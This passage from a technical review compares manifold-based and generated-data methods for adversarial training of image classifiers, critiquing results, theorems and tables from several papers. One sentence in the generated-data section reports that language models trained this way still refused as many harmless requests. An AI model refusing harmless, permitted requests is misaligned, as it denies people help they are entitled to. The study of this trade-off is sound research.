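| Both | 31.8 | 51.2 | 56.1 | 51.6 | 14.3 | 51.4 | 29.7 |

The combined method did best on all seven attacks. On-manifold training alone did well against fog and warping, which change an image smoothly over large areas, but badly against Gabor noise, JPEG and L2 attacks, which can use fine patterns. We would expect this if latent examples mostly teach a classifier to handle large-scale changes. A stronger latent attack in training helped further. Accuracy under fog rose from 22.4% to 31.8% as the latent budget increased from 0.005 to 0.02.

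Some of the advantage could come from training on two adversarial examples per image instead of one. The advantage was also less consistent with TRADES, where adding latent examples helped against fog, warping, JPEG and L2 attacks but slightly reduced accuracy under snow and Gabor noise.

*Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022) proposes a similar method for classifiers that recognise human actions from the positions of a person's joints rather than from photographs. Its training loss has one part each for unaltered, on-manifold and off-manifold examples. The on-manifold examples are meant to improve both accuracy and robustness, while the more aggressive off-manifold ones are meant to add robustness.

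### Tests on CIFAR-10

The closest thing to a replication is *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021), by Lau, Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the original one. They applied the dual method to CIFAR-10 with the usual pixel budget of 8/255 and tested it on real photographs. They also used AutoAttack, which Lin and colleagues had not.

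The dual method had lower clean and robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training when it used a generative adversarial network as the manifold. Lau and colleagues attribute this to inexact reconstruction. The classifier trained on the generator's versions of the photographs, which differ visibly from the originals, but was tested on the originals.

Their own method uses a normalizing flow, which reproduces every photograph exactly. It also changes the code and the pixels of the same image at once, instead of making two separate examples:

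$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\ \|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta} L\left(\theta,\ G\left(G^{-1}(x)+\lambda\right)+\delta,\ y\right)$$

Here G⁻¹ turns a photograph into its code, and G turns the code back into an image. The full method, Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training, first blends two training photographs and their labels, as Mixup does, and then attacks the blend. Attacking the two photographs separately and then blending them would be weaker, because blending two worst-case changes generally doesn't produce the worst-case change for the blended image.

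| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.69% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Pixel examples | 84.15% | 49.85% | 44.71% |
| Dual method, adversarial network | 82.77% | 45.01% | 34.08% |
| Dual method, flow | 86.49% | 49.58% | 43.37% |
| Joint examples, adversarial network | 76.43% | 47.04% | 43.10% |
| Joint examples, flow | 82.75% | 53.15% | 47.47% |
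| Joint examples, flow, with blending | 83.16% | 53.68% | 47.58% |
| TRADES | 82.86% | 53.88% | 48.87% |

Using a flow instead of an adversarial network as the generator raised the dual method's clean accuracy by 3.7 points and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.3 points.

Even so, none of these methods comes close to eliminating the loss of clean accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training lost 10.5 points. The dual method with a flow lost 8.2, but it was also 1.3 points less robust under AutoAttack, so part of the improvement may come from trading robustness for accuracy. An earlier method that blends images without a generator reached nearly the same clean accuracy (86.45%) but was less robust (41.27% under AutoAttack).

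Lau and colleagues' full method mainly improved robustness, and its clean accuracy was 1.0 point lower than that of ordinary adversarial training. To check whether the extra robustness came only from allowing larger changes, they doubled the pixel budget of ordinary adversarial training to 16/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack reached 47.32%, similar to the full method's, but its clean accuracy fell to 68.91%. The latent changes therefore do more than enlarge the attack. However, TRADES, which needs no generator, was 1.3 points more robust than the full method and only 0.3 points less accurate on clean images.

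The table also casts some doubt on the earlier results from Lin and colleagues, who used only PGD and similar attacks. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the measured robustness of ordinary adversarial training by 5.1 points and that of the dual method with an adversarial network by 10.9 points, so they may have overestimated how robust their combined network was. AutoAttack results on their data set would settle this.

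Only some of the gains against unfamiliar attacks carried over from the adversarial network to the flow. With the adversarial network, the dual method was about 10 to 12 points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training under warping, JPEG and L2 attacks. With the flow, the advantage under warping grew to about 15 points, but the JPEG and L2 advantages disappeared. Lau and colleagues attribute the adversarial network's JPEG and L2 gains to its inexact images. If they are right, those gains came from training on slightly wrong reconstructions rather than from knowledge of the true manifold.

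The full method did much better on Lin and colleagues' generated images. Its clean accuracy was 73.72%, 1.0 point below normal training, and its accuracy under the pixel attack was 50.85%, 12 points above ordinary adversarial training. It also beat TRADES on both measures. The contrast with CIFAR-10 suggests the method works best when the test images come from a known generator, although the two data sets also differ in image size, number of training images and pixel budget.

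Results on CIFAR-100 were similar to those on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 75.73% with normal training and 57.72% with ordinary adversarial training. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the dual method raised clean accuracy to 59.99% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.08% to 19.34%. The full method lowered clean accuracy to 55.83% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 23.97%.

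Lau and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with latent changes and blending, but left out pixel changes because those lower clean accuracy. The network's clean accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 95.2% for normal training.

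## Can a learned manifold improve pixel-space adversarial training?

The dual methods train a classifier on pixel-space and on-manifold examples together. A learned manifold can also help without altering the set of allowed pixel changes. It can be used to choose which training images to attack, correct an attacked image before it reaches the classifier, or guide the search for the worst change. Choosing which images to attack recovered about a fifth of the lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about half on a second data set, with almost no change in robustness, though much of this gain may not come from the manifold. There is no good evidence yet that the other two uses reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

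### Attacking only part of each batch

Yi, Lai and Li (2026) argue in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* that perturbations with a large component normal to the data manifold distort the decision boundary and so lower clean accuracy. Their method, Tangent Direction Guided Adversarial Training (TART), was first released in 2024. It trains on the attacked version of an image only if the perturbation moves the image relatively far along the manifold, and otherwise trains on the unaltered image.

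The method needs the tangent directions at every training image. Mahler and colleagues got theirs from diffusion maps, but Yi and colleagues use an autoencoder, with codes of 128 numbers for CIFAR-10. They change one number of an image's code by several small amounts, decode the results and use principal component analysis to estimate one tangent direction from the decoded images. Repeating this for all 128 numbers gives the columns of a matrix A. If x* is the attacked version of x, the tangent part of the perturbation has length

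$$\left\|A\,(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}(x^{*}-x)\right\|$$

During training, TART runs PGD with the full pixel budget on every image in a batch and ranks the images by this length. It keeps the attacked versions of the top half and replaces the rest with the original images. In the earlier example of a line in the direction (0.6, 0.8), a perturbation of (ε, ε) moves an image 1.4ε along the line and 0.2ε away from it, while (−ε, ε) moves it 0.2ε along the line and 1.4ε away. TART would train on the first attacked image and replace the second with its original.

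The method computes the tangent directions once, before training, so an epoch takes only about 1.25 times as long as in ordinary adversarial training. But it has to store two 3,072 by 128 matrices for each image, which comes to about 157 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 at four bytes per number. Computing the directions in advance also rules out random crops and flips, because a flipped image has different tangent directions.

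| Data set | Training method | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial training | 81.53% | 37.06% | 35.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | TART | 83.47% | 37.72% | 36.58% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Normal | 55.97% | 7.50% | 0.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary adversarial training | 49.94% | 26.50% | 25.34% |
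| Tiny ImageNet | TART | 53.19% | 26.56% | 25.11% |

TART recovered 1.9 of the 9.2 points of clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, it recovered 3.3 of the 6.0 points lost, with a pixel budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

Yi and colleagues also combined TART with three other forms of adversarial training, which raised clean accuracy each time and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 to 1.6 points. One of the three was geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), where "geometry" refers to an image's distance from the decision boundary. GAIRAT gives more weight to images that PGD can push across the boundary in few steps, and it learns no manifold. Without TART, it reached 81.37% clean accuracy and 36.03% under AutoAttack, practically the same as ordinary adversarial training.

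#### Does the tangent part explain the gain?

TART leaves half of each batch unaltered, and clean accuracy might have risen regardless of which half it chose. A control that picked the half at random would show whether the choice matters, but Yi and colleagues do not report one. They also tried attacking the top 75% of images instead of the top 50%. Clean accuracy was 81.53% with no unaltered images, 82.14% with a quarter and 83.47% with half, as we would expect if the gain came only from leaving images unaltered.

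However, robust accuracy did not fall, though simply attacking fewer images would normally lower it. The choice of images may therefore matter. Alternatively, attacking fewer images might have reduced robust overfitting, in which a network gets better at resisting attacks on its training images while its robustness on new images declines. Training without crops and flips makes such overfitting more likely, and the baseline here was weak, with ordinary adversarial training reaching 35.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.7% in Lau and colleagues' tests.

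A simulated data set gives better evidence. Yi and colleagues drew points from a hemisphere, divided it into 4, 8 or 16 classes and placed it in a space of 100, 200 or 400 dimensions, so they knew the tangent directions exactly. They compared TART, which attacked the quarter of the points with the largest tangent parts, with a reversed version that attacked the quarter with the smallest. Both versions left another quarter unaltered and ignored the rest.

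TART had higher clean and robust accuracy in all 18 settings. For example, with 400 dimensions, 8 classes and a budget of 0.01, clean accuracy was 96.9% compared with 91.7%, and robust accuracy was 54.1% compared with 50.9%. So the choice of which points are attacked during training affects accuracy, at least on a hemisphere.

The reason could still be something other than distance from the manifold. Stutz and colleagues argue that the loss of a well-trained classifier changes along the manifold mainly near class boundaries. If so, points with large tangent parts are probably close to a boundary and need protection most, but the reversed version leaves them unprotected. Choosing points directly by their distance from the boundary would separate the two explanations.

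The paper's theoretical argument does not help to decide between them. It shows that a classifier's error on clean data differs from its error on the training data by at most four times the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Attacked images that lie off the manifold never overlap with real ones, so the bound is 4 whether their normal part is small or large. Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 4 is uninformative. Leaving any half of the images unaltered lowers the bound to 2, which is still too high to be useful.

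The ranking also depends on the autoencoder. For a normally trained network, the angle between perturbations and the estimated tangent space ranged from 57 to 81 degrees across images. The average was 74 degrees, only slightly more tangential than a random direction, which would make an angle of about 78 degrees with a 128-dimensional space. With 64-dimensional codes, TART still reached 83.13% clean accuracy, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.85%, no better than ordinary adversarial training.

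### An autoencoder in front of the classifier

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, use an autoencoder to correct attacked images instead of selecting them. They train the autoencoder M on clean images and then pass every image through it before the classifier F. The attack during training takes account of M:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\left(F_\theta(M(x+\delta)),\ y\right)\right]$$

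The idea is that M pulls an attacked image back towards the manifold, which leaves the classifier with an easier task. Li and colleagues also use M in adversarial distillation, where a small student network learns to imitate a larger network that already resists attacks. Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 look spectacular:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under a single-step attack | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
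|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.75% | 58.72% | 53.51% | 48.45% |
| The same with the autoencoder | 82.34% | 79.21% | 82.19% | 82.20% |
| Adversarial distillation (AdaAD) | 85.45% | 61.03% | 56.50% | 51.15% |
| The same with the autoencoder | 85.27% | 82.45% | 85.06% | 85.15% |
| Ordinary distillation | 87.82% | 41.24% | 9.39% | 1.86% |
| The same with the autoencoder | 88.46% | 64.52% | 68.10% | 77.74% |

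A robust accuracy of 85% would be about 10 points above the best of the 186 models in Bunzel's 2026 comparison. But Li and colleagues state that their method works only if the attacker does not know about the autoencoder. They say an attacker who knows about it could target the autoencoder and the classifier together, "significantly weakening the autoencoder's effectiveness". The changes within the budget that cause errors still exist when part of the system is secret, so these figures are not robust accuracy in the usual sense.

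The table also suggests that the test attacks targeted the classifier alone. With the autoencoder, the crude single-step attack did more damage than PGD, and AutoAttack did about the same damage as PGD or less. Attacks on the whole system would produce the opposite order. The ordinary distillation rows also suggest this, because adding the autoencoder raised the student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 2% to 78%, even though this student never trained on adversarial examples. A perturbation tuned precisely to one classifier easily stops working when another network modifies the image first.

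M also seems unlikely to have learned a manifold. For CIFAR-10, it has three convolutional layers with three small filters each, 252 parameters in total, and it never compresses the image into a short code. Each output pixel depends only on a 7 by 7 patch of input pixels. Such a network can smooth or recolour small patches, but it cannot detect whether the whole image looks like a cat.

Transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares examples on a different network, are a more realistic test of a secret defence. The autoencoder made much less difference against these attacks. With 110 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, it raised accuracy from 61.9% to 64.0% against AutoAttack examples made on a ResNet-34, but lowered it from 67.4% to 66.6% against examples made on a VGG-16. With 200 epochs, it raised accuracy by 5.2 and 3.4 points, respectively.

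Li and colleagues suggest training many autoencoders and replacing the one in use if an attacker discovers it. But the autoencoders are tiny and learn from public images, so an attacker could train similar ones and look for changes that work against all of them. Even if the autoencoder stays secret, the method doesn't reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. Adding the autoencoder to ordinary adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on Tiny ImageNet.

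### Steering the attack with class generators

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* uses one learned model per class to steer the attack. It is designed for long-tailed data, where a few classes have most of the training images. In its main test on CIFAR-100, the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. If the largest class keeps all 500 of its images, the smallest has 5.

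The method measures realism in feature space, meaning the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. For each class y, a small generator G_y turns a code z of 128 numbers into such a feature vector. The distance of a feature vector u from the class is

$$d_y(u) = \min_z \|u - G_y(z)\|^2$$

and the attack looks for the pixel change within the usual budget that maximises

$$L\left(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y\right) - \lambda\, d_y\left(\phi(x+\delta)\right)$$

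where φ(x + δ) is the feature vector of the altered image. A change that raises the loss but takes the features far from the class scores badly. A separate penalty pushes the weight vectors of the classes in the final layer towards equal lengths and equal angles, so that common classes do not squeeze out rare ones. With three classes, for instance, the vectors would be 120 degrees apart.

| Training method, CIFAR-100 with imbalance 100 | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy averaged over classes | Rare classes under AutoAttack |
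|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training (PGD) | 55.3% | 24.6% | 39.8% | 11.2% |
| Base method for the ablation | 56.1% | 25.9% | 40.6% | 12.1% |
| Base with the manifold term | 56.3% | 27.6% | 42.1% | 15.8% |
| Base with the angle penalty | 56.5% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 14.9% |
| Full method | 62.3% | 34.6% | 51.8% | 20.0% |

The full method beats ordinary adversarial training by 7.0 points on clean images and 10.0 under AutoAttack. The manifold term alone raised clean accuracy by 0.2 points, less than the standard deviation between runs, but it helped more with robustness, especially for rare classes. The angle penalty alone added 0.4 points of clean accuracy, while the two together added 6.2, and the paper does not explain why the combined gain is so much larger. It also does not report results for a normally trained network, so readers can't tell how much of the accuracy lost to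 adversarial training the method recovers.

#### What the generators learn

The paper trains each generator by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,z}\left\|G_y(z)-\phi(x)\right\|^2$$

where x is a random image of the class and z is a random code drawn independently of it. This loss does not produce a manifold. The generator cannot tell from the code which image it has to match, so its best strategy is to output the average feature vector of the class every time. Suppose a class has only one feature, which is −1 for half of its images and 1 for the other half. An output of 0 has an expected loss of 1, while an output of 1 has an expected loss of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The best generator therefore outputs 0 for every code, although no image in the class has that value.

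With generators like this, d_y is the squared distance to the class average. The penalty would keep attacked images close to a typical member of the class and treat unusual but genuine members as unrealistic. An autoencoder avoids this problem because its encoder gives each image its own code. Searching for each image's best code during training would also work.

The appendix describes the generators' layers but gives no other loss. However, one of its experiments is inconsistent with a constant generator. The algorithm takes a few gradient steps to find the minimum over z, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 32.4% with no steps to 37.5% with five. These steps would have had no effect if every code gave the same output. The generators in this experiment may therefore have been trained with a different loss from the printed one, or training may have stopped well short of the printed loss's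 minimum.

The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. For the full method at the same imbalance, accuracy under AutoAttack is 34.6% in the main results, 31.5% in a comparison of imbalance levels, and up to 37.6% in the experiment with gradient steps. A plot of robust accuracy for individual classes has an axis running from 40% to 60%, yet the reported average over classes is 27.4%.

#### Why clean and balanced accuracy differ

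Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies. It equals ordinary accuracy when the test set has the same number of images in each class. The full method's clean accuracy is 62.3% and its balanced accuracy is 51.8%, so the test set probably contains more images of the common classes. The paper does not give the test set's composition.

The paper takes its balanced measures from *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which appears to have used an unbalanced test set. CIFAR-10 normally has 1,000 test images per class, which would make every class accuracy a multiple of 0.1%. But for one method, *TAET* reports 58.63% for dogs and 78.29% for ships. These match 163 correct out of 278 and 101 out of 129, and shrinking the test set in the same proportions as the training set would leave 278 dogs and 129 ships.

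Ordinary accuracy can be misleading on such a test set. The supplement to *TAET* reports results for AT-BSL, an earlier method for long-tailed data. As the imbalance on CIFAR-10 rose from 10 to 100, the method's ordinary clean accuracy rose from 77.7% to 81.9%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 72.7% to 54.7%. The network got worse at recognising rare classes, but the test set contained fewer examples of them. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping its test sets balanced.

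The balanced figures are therefore the better guide to the manifold-constrained method, which still leads by a wide margin on them. However, the baselines look unusually strong. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) reports a clean accuracy of about 34% for RoBal, another method for long-tailed data, on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance of 50. The manifold paper gives RoBal a balanced accuracy of 44.8% at an imbalance of 100, which should be harder. Both used a ResNet-18. Differences in training might account for some of this gap, but an independent replication would be more useful than further comparison of the published numbers.

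#### Two theorems with errors

The paper also claims to prove that its training controls the ordinary robust loss, up to a remainder that shrinks as λ grows. The proof adds the distance penalty to the loss, whereas the training method subtracts it. With the subtraction, the argument gives a different result. If x* is the most damaging image within the pixel budget, then

$$L(\theta,x^{*},y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\, d_y(\phi(x+\delta))\right]+\lambda\, d_y(\phi(x^{*}))$$

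The remainder now has a factor of λ, so the guarantee usually gets weaker as the penalty gets stronger. This makes sense because a heavy penalty stops the attack from exploring changes that leave the manifold. The classifier is then trained on few such changes, much as it would be if all its training examples were on the manifold.

A second theorem states that wide angles between the class vectors make every prediction robust up to a fixed perturbation budget. This cannot be right, because an image whose feature vector lies exactly halfway between two class vectors gets the same score for both classes, however wide the angle is, and a tiny change to the image can change the prediction. Wide angles may well help in practice, but the theorem does not show that they do.

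### Similar gains without a learned manifold

Redgrave and Czajka obtained larger gains in clean accuracy than TART by protecting the important parts of each training image from the attack. To find these parts, they took a network that had already been adversarially trained and computed the gradient of its output with respect to the image. They then protected the smallest set of colour values that accounted for at least half of the gradient's total size. For a set of bird photographs, they also tried hand-drawn outlines of the birds. During testing, the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255.

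| Data set and network | Clean, normal training | Clean, ordinary adversarial training | Clean, important parts protected | AutoAttack, ordinary adversarial training | AutoAttack, important parts protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91.7% | 74.4% | 82.3% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 93.6% | 83.9% | 86.1% | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 70.9% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
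| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | 74.7% | 57.4% | 63.9% | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| Birds, ResNet-50, outlines by people | 73.7% | 34.6% | 52.3% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Birds, ResNet-50, automatic selection | 73.7% | 34.6% | 57.2% | 4.6% | 1.6% |

Clean accuracy rose in every case, but robustness often fell. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.2 points while accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 9.0. TART's 1.9-point gain in clean accuracy on a similar network is more valuable because its robust accuracy did not fall.

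The method looks better against weaker attackers. With a budget of 1/255, the same WideResNet was 1.2 points more robust than with ordinary adversarial training, and with 2/255 the two methods were about equal. Redgrave and Czajka argue that small budgets matter more because people can notice large changes. They asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. The participants, who knew what to look for, spotted over 80% of the changes at 8/255 but almost always missed those at 1/255.

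Results for friendly adversarial training, in the same comparison, suggest that much of the gain comes from training on weaker attacks. This method uses no manifold or map of important pixels, and it picks the misclassified example with the lowest loss instead of the highest. On CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet, it reached 63.0% clean accuracy and 15.5% under AutoAttack, so it gained nearly as much accuracy as protecting the important parts did and lost less robustness. On the birds with ResNet-50, it did slightly better on both measures than training with human-drawn outlines.

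Pixel-reweighted adversarial training, another method in the comparison, reduces the attack's budget on the *unimportant* pixels, which is roughly the opposite of what Redgrave and Czajka propose. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it still raised clean accuracy to 80.0% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 34.9%, close to the results of protecting the important pixels. If opposite choices of pixels help about equally, the choice probably isn't the main reason for the gain. The same doubt applies to TART until someone compares it with friendly adversarial training or a random half of each batch under the same conditions.

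Adversarial examples that ignore the manifold can raise clean accuracy above that of normal training. AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a network on unaltered images and regular adversarial examples but gives each kind its own batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale a network's internal values using their mean and variance, which differ between the two kinds of image. After training, the network uses only the normalisation layers for unaltered images. This method raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large classifier, by 0.7 points. AdvProp does not aim to resist pixel attacks, so it doesn't remove the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. But it suggests that unrealistic training examples need not harm clean accuracy if the network can process them separately.

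## Does training on newly generated data reduce the accuracy cost?

Training on newly generated images has reduced the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than on-manifold or guided attacks have. The method also uses a learned generative model, but only to produce extra training images. The attack on those images is ordinary PGD, which can leave the manifold. In the most controlled comparison, the extra images recovered more than half of the lost clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. Clean accuracy barely rose in the one ImageNet test with published before-and-after figures. In language models, a similar method made attacks much less successful but did not reduce how many harmless requests the models refused.

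### Sample first, then attack

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, set out the procedure in three steps. They first train an ordinary classifier f and a generative model on the original training images, which number 50,000 for CIFAR-10. They then draw a large number of new images from the generative model and label them with f. Finally, they train a new network adversarially on a mixture of real and generated images:

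$$\min_{\theta}\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real }(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated }x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,f(x))\right]$$

Here α is the weight on real images. Both attacks have the full pixel budget, so the network also learns to resist changes normal to the manifold, which on-manifold training leaves out. The generative model determines only where the attacks start.

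Errors in the generator do less harm when training uses random samples than when it uses latent attacks, because random sampling reaches the generator's bad regions only as often as they occur, while a latent attack searches for them.

Generated images can also improve robust accuracy when their labels are inaccurate. Gowal and colleagues labelled theirs with a classifier that was right on 95.68% of CIFAR-10 test images. When they replaced it with one that was right on only 74.47%, a large network trained with the generated images still reached a robust accuracy of 59.83%, compared with 57.14% for the same architecture trained without them.

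### Why images from the same data help

The generative model learns from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so it is not obvious that its samples add anything. Gowal and colleagues argue that useful samples must come from roughly the same distribution as the real images without duplicating them. To check this, they drew 10,000 images from each source and found each image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other samples from that source. For an ideal generator, each group would supply a third of the neighbours. For DDPM, an early diffusion model, the shares were 29%, 29% and 42%. For images blended by Mixup, 90% of the neighbours were training images, which may explain why blending helps adversarial training so little.

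The choice of generator mattered a lot. With a medium-sized network and a million extra images, robust accuracy was 60.7% when the images came from DDPM, 58.2% with the adversarial network StyleGAN2 and 55.5% with a variational autoencoder, compared with 54.4% without extra images.

Even very unrealistic images helped slightly. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled from it, which gives coloured blurs. Robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points, a little over twice the standard deviation between baseline runs. They proved that for a network of unlimited capacity, three conditions are enough for generated data to work as well as the true distribution:

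- The labelling classifier is correct on every realistic image.
- The generator never produces an unrealistic image that is an adversarial example for that classifier.
- The generator has some chance of producing images in every region of realistic ones.

None of these requires most samples to look realistic. But a real network has limited capacity and uses some of it on every unrealistic image, so better generators should still give better results.

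### From one million images to 300 million

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training procedure but replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. EDM generates images of a requested class, so the images did not need a classifier to label them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) then used a larger network and data set. Its best network trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different generated images and the real training set.

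The table shows progress on CIFAR-10 with a pixel budget of 8/255. The first five rows use WideResNet-70-16, and the last uses a deeper version. In the first three rows, robust accuracy is measured against another attack as well as AutoAttack, which makes almost no difference.

| Source | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline (2020) | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
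| Gowal and colleagues | 1 million | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best previous network of this kind that trained on additional real photographs had a robust accuracy of 65.87%, so generated images were about as useful as a large collection of real ones.

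#### How much of the lost accuracy comes back

The rows above differ in training length as well as data. Wang and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison with a smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, in which the number of training steps stayed the same and only the number of generated images changed. These are the best accuracies each network reached during training:

| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
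|---|---|---|
| none | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 55.71% |
| 200,000 | 89.71% | 59.91% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |

Bunzel reports that a normally trained network of this architecture has a clean accuracy of about 96.0%. Adversarial training without generated images therefore lost about 11.5 points, and adding a million generated images recovered 6.6 of them. Longer training with 20 million images raised clean accuracy to 92.44%, recovering 7.9 of the 11.5 points. Robust accuracy also rose by 9 to 13 points.

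This is good evidence that much of the accuracy cost comes from too few training images. The robust overfitting mentioned earlier also supports this. Without generated data, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked early at 54.4% and fell to 45.3% by the end of training, but with 500,000 or more generated images it did not fall.

There was still a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, however. When Wang and colleagues trained using TRADES and a million generated images, raising its penalty weight from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 62.32% to 63.35%. The table also shows that, at a fixed training length, going from 1 million to 50 million images added only 0.1 points of clean accuracy. The later gains needed larger networks and longer training.

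Image quality mattered more than quantity beyond a million images. When Wang and colleagues cut EDM's sampling from 20 steps to 5, the Fréchet Inception Distance worsened from 1.8 to 35.5. Clean accuracy fell from 91.12% to 88.92% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.35% to 57.78%, though the poorer images were still better than no generated images.

#### Results on other data sets

The benefit is less consistent on CIFAR-100. A million DDPM images raised the large network's robust accuracy from 30.03% to 33.49% but slightly lowered its clean accuracy, from 60.86% to 60.46%. With 50 million EDM images, Wang and colleagues reached 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% robust accuracy.

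Training on generated data raised clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 51.56% to 53.62% when the generator had learned only from Tiny ImageNet, and to 65.19% when it had learned from all of ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so most of the larger gain probably came from the extra real photographs the generator had learned from.

Gowal and colleagues found almost no effect on ImageNet itself. Clean accuracy rose from 68.74% to 68.78% and robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30%. ImageNet already has over a million real images, and the generators of 2021 modelled it less well than they modelled CIFAR-10, so the test does not show what current generators could do.

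### Would more data finish the job?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach could go. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images of seven levels of quality. They then fitted formulas such as

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data set grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better images lower E, but even for perfect ones the fitted value is about 0.5, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

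Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their best network took over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates by almost nine orders of magnitude from one family of architectures. The formula's loss also combines clean and attacked images, so the limit doesn't determine how much of the accuracy cost would remain.

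#### Attacked images that people misclassify

A limit below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong or that some attacked images have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The team members also rated their confidence and classified the originals.

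The raters' accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had been right on all 7,371 images where the attack failed to fool the network, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network, for example by seeing a deer in what had been a picture of a horse. The others no longer showed any clear object.

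This limits the robust accuracy that a classifier can reach while agreeing with people. If all 727 images are unanswerable, the highest possible score is about 92.7%. However, a classifier might recover the original label from an image that people find unclear, without contradicting them. Counting only the roughly 280 images that clearly show another class raises the limit to about 97%. These figures come from attacks on a single network. Attacks on a more robust one could make other images invalid, so the real limit may be lower.

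Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people is 96.46%. The correction favours this network because the study removed only images that the network had misclassified.

The study is small, and its raters knew its purpose. The match between the human score and the formula's result, both 90%, is also weaker evidence than it seems. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly look like noise and rarely confuse people, so the same calculation for such a network would probably give a much higher human score.

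The finding still weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that the wide gaps between CIFAR-10 classes allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured those gaps only between images in the data set. A change of 8/255 can apparently turn a few horse images into pictures that people call deer, even though no deer image in the data set is that close to them. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that this also happens during training, in which case the network learns labels that don't match what people see. Some of the remaining accuracy loss may therefore come from allowing pixel changes this large, which more data would not fix.

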